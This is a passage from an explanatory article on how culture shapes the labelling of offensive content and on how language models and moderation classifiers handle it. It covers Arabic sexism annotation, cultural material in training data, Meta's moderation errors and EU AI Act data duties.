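| Australia | 78.0% | 78.0% |
| South Africa | 78.0% | 77.4% |
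| Singapore | 74.7% | 73.3% |

Naming a country changed between 6.5% and 8% of GPT-4's answers but did not improve any country's score. For Singapore, if 7% of the answers changed, about 2.8% of all answers went from wrong to right and 4.2% from right to wrong.

These results are now old, and even then they did not hold for every model. GPT-3.5 matched the Singaporean labels slightly more often than the American ones. In 2026, Saakyan and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano to answer as people from different cultural quadrants, with mixed results. Another 2026 study, on Arabic, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra eight examples of one annotator's labels and asked it to judge as that person would. This reduced its errors for Saudi and Egyptian annotators but increased them for Moroccans, from 20.6% to 23.7%. Neither study repeated the CREHate test, so it is uncertain how much naming a country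 would help the strongest current models.

### What a two-to-one vote hides

For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect judged whether the comments in that dialect were sexist. The annotators had to be citizens of the relevant country who were born there and still lived there.

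The three annotators split two to one on 34.1% of the comments. The researchers had included extra comments that were likely to be sexist, so the rate would probably be different in a random sample. But the annotators were all from the same country and aged 20 to 31, so one label per culture would still hide these splits. An annotator chosen at random from the three would disagree with the majority on a third of the split comments, and so match the majority labels on only about 89% of the whole dataset.

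Bazaid and Zubiaga compared three ways of using the votes to train two Arabic language models. This table gives the average results for models trained on all three dialects:

| Method | What a model learns from a two-to-one vote for "sexist" | Macro-F1 | Distance from the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | The comment is sexist | 0.765 | 0.496 |
| Soft label | The comment is two-thirds sexist | 0.774 | 0.462 |
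| Separate annotators | Which two annotators said yes and which said no | 0.774 | 0.447 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for sexist and non-sexist comments. The distance measures how well a model reproduces the split:

distance = 2 × |share of annotators who said "sexist" − share the model predicts|

A distance of 0 is a perfect match and 2 is the worst possible. If two of three annotators call a comment sexist, a prediction of 100% has a distance of 0.67 and one of 80% has a distance of 0.27. If all three call it sexist, the distances are 0 and 0.4. Less confident predictions therefore score better on comments that split the annotators and worse on unanimous ones. The results with soft labels mostly followed this pattern. The differences in Macro-F1 were too small to distinguish from chance.

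No training method enabled the models to reliably identify the comments that divided people. Given one comment that people labelled differently and one that they all labelled the same, the best model ranked the first as more contentious 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A platform that used these models to choose which comments to send to human moderators would miss many contentious ones.

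The majority labels also hid a difference between models. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.799 across the three dialects and AraBERT, one of the two trained models, scored 0.771, but they made opposite kinds of mistake. Between 71% and 86% of GPT-5.6 Terra's errors were comments it wrongly labelled sexist. Many were religious advice about modest dress. For example, all three Egyptian annotators had chosen "not sexist" for a comment telling women that the hijab is an obligation. The trained models more often missed sexism that contained no insult, such as a comment that a wife's duty is to obey and raise the children.

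GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly flagged comments even with the annotators' definition of sexism, and it wrongly flagged more with a broader definition. A written standard therefore helped, but the model still did not apply it as the annotators did. It is unclear whether the model was biased against religious content or used a different standard for sexism. One person categorised the errors, so the count of each type is approximate.

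The study can't show whether Saudis, Egyptians and Moroccans would disagree about the same comment, because each group labelled only comments in its own dialect. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have each group label comments in the other two dialects.

### How much cultural material reaches a model

A carefully recorded split has no effect on a model that never trains on it. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu and colleagues used a language model to tag 5.6 million texts for cultural content, from festivals and food to preferences and social customs. The table compares a public dataset from each stage of training:

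| Stage | Dataset | Cultural share | Cultural share in humanities and arts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial training on web pages | CulturaX | 65.0% | 88% |
| Learning to follow instructions | Dolci Instruct | 12.1% | 49% |
| Learning which answers to prefer | UltraFeedback | 17.9% | 36% |
| Learning to reason | OpenThoughts | 0.8% | 26% |

The paper describes a consistent decline in the cultural share after the first stage, but the share is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. The paper attributes the decline largely to the growing emphasis on mathematics, code and science, but this explains only part of it. If Dolci Instruct had the same mix of subjects as CulturaX but kept its own cultural share within each subject, about 26% of it would be cultural, still far below 65%.

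Some of the remaining gap may come from the method. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole web documents but only the users' side of the later datasets, and a long document has more chances to mention a holiday or a dish. They also sampled heavily from web pages in languages other than English. The exact size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but they found so little cultural material in the reasoning data that a better method would be unlikely to change that result.

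The researchers also tested two remedies on a small, 3.35-billion-parameter model. Further training a finished version on only the cultural items barely changed its score on NormAd, a collection of stories about etiquette, and lowered its mathematics score by five points. The other remedy kept all the instruction data and added tags for culture, place and subject to the items. Compared with training on the same data without tags, this raised the NormAd score from 65.4% to 73.4% and the score on BBQ, a test of social bias, by six points. The mathematics score did not fall, but the score on a test of everyday cultural knowledge fell by one point.

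The tagging instructions also used examples from NormAd and BBQ, so the tags may have been especially useful on those two tests. Even so, the result suggests that keeping information about an item's culture with the item can help a model.

### Errors by moderators and errors by classifiers

People have lost posts and accounts because platforms misunderstood what they wrote. The best-documented case happened on Facebook and Instagram during the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021. In September 2022, the consultancy BSR published a review commissioned by their owner, Meta. BSR found that Meta had wrongly removed more Arabic than Hebrew content per user. It also found that Meta had left up too much harmful Hebrew content, largely because it had no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and had lost Hebrew-speaking moderators.

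Moderators and classifiers probably both contributed to the Arabic errors. Meta may not have sent Palestinian posts to moderators who understood the dialect, so moderators could misread individual posts. Its Arabic classifiers were also likely to be less accurate on Palestinian Arabic, which is less common than other dialects. The classifiers were trained on moderators' past decisions, so if moderators had repeatedly misread a Palestinian phrase, a classifier could repeat the mistake on every post that used it.

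BSR presents these as possible or likely causes and didn't measure how many errors each produced. The number of cases also rose as much as tenfold on peak days, and Meta had too few Arabic and Hebrew speakers to handle them. In one incident, a contractor's employee copied terms from an updated US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, and Instagram's software then hid #AlAqsa from search results without any classifier having to learn the mistake. People had been using the hashtag for the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of Islam's holiest sites.

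BSR's *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta’s Impacts in Israel and Palestine* made 21 recommendations, including sending Arabic posts to moderators by dialect and region. Meta (2025) reports that it launched such a system in November 2024 and expects fewer errors, but it gives no error rates before or after the change. Better routing should help moderators immediately, but a classifier trained on their old decisions will keep repeating their mistakes until someone corrects those labels and retrains it. Meta also decided not to track the prevalence of posts attacking particular groups, such as antisemitic or Islamophobic posts, citing limited resources.

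The same division appears in North Africa. On the human side, moderators at both TikTok and Meta told Elswah that they received posts from anywhere in the Arab world, and one blamed most mistakes on not understanding the language. The word *qar'a*, for example, means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. A TikTok moderator described reviewing about 170 videos a day, each within a minute, which leaves little time to look anything up.

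Researchers who build Arabic language tools said that companies had hired annotators who did not speak North African dialects, which led to mistakes in the training labels. Content creators noticed that Instagram instantly hid comments containing "Allahu Akbar", a phrase people use in prayer and to express joy. One researcher suggested that nobody on the team training the model had known enough to object. That is plausible, but an outsider can't tell whether the cause was bad labels, too few examples or a simple keyword filter.

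Elswah and colleagues found that some moderators who didn't know Tamil judged Tamil posts from English machine translations. Kenyans handled most Kiswahili moderation, including posts from Tanzania. Quechua moderators worked from a policy that had been translated from English to Spanish and then to Quechua, and some of its examples of offensive words made no sense in Quechua.

In the study's survey of 562 users, 58% of Tamil speakers said a platform had removed or restricted their posts, compared with 22% of Kiswahili speakers. Some of those posts may have broken the rules, so these figures don't measure moderation errors. The interviews are better evidence of how these errors happen than of how common they are.

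### What to record about annotators

Many of these failures would be easier to trace if datasets recorded who had labelled them. Xu and Jurgens note that even among datasets that publish individual annotators' answers, only a few report anything about the annotators' identities. A useful record would include:

- where the annotators grew up and live now, and which languages and dialects they know well
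- their age, gender and other characteristics likely to affect the task, if they agree to share them
- how the builder recruited, tested and excluded people
- the full guidelines, who wrote them, and whether they asked for personal opinions or the application of a rule
- every individual answer, including "I don't know", and the method for turning answers into a reference label
- which culture or region each item concerns

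It is important to record how annotators were selected, because selection can change the labels. Bazaid and Zubiaga at first chose annotators only by where they lived, but some annotators gave very different answers from the rest. The researchers then added citizenship and country of birth as criteria. This probably selected people who knew local norms better, but it also excluded immigrants, whose different answers may have been sincere.

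Datasets need individual answers as well as group information, because a person's group doesn't reliably predict their labels. People can also be inconsistent. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which annotators changed their answers about a quarter of the time across four tasks. Asking annotators to label a few items twice shows how much of the disagreement between them could come from this inconsistency. In the Arabic study, annotators repeated their earlier label 93% of the time.

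Detailed records can also identify annotators. Each dialect in that study had two men and one woman, so publishing gender beside each answer would reveal all of the woman's judgements to anyone who knew she had taken part. With so few annotators, builders may have to describe them only as a group or restrict access to the data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act will make some of this good practice a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting where people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Providers must manage how they label the data and examine the data for harmful biases.

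These duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The delay was partly meant to give companies time to obtain the technical standards that turn the legal requirements into concrete procedures.

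The December 2027 date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, education and access to essential services. Ordinary social media moderation is not listed, so Article 10 would not generally apply to classifiers like Meta's.

It would apply to a system that ranks job applicants in Poland partly by how polite their letters are. If Americans had labelled the training letters, the provider would have good reason to ask people in Poland to check the labels. But the article does not specify who must label the data, how many labels to check, or what to do if informed Poles disagree about a letter. In that case, the provider would still have to choose between a majority label, the full votes and a written standard of politeness.
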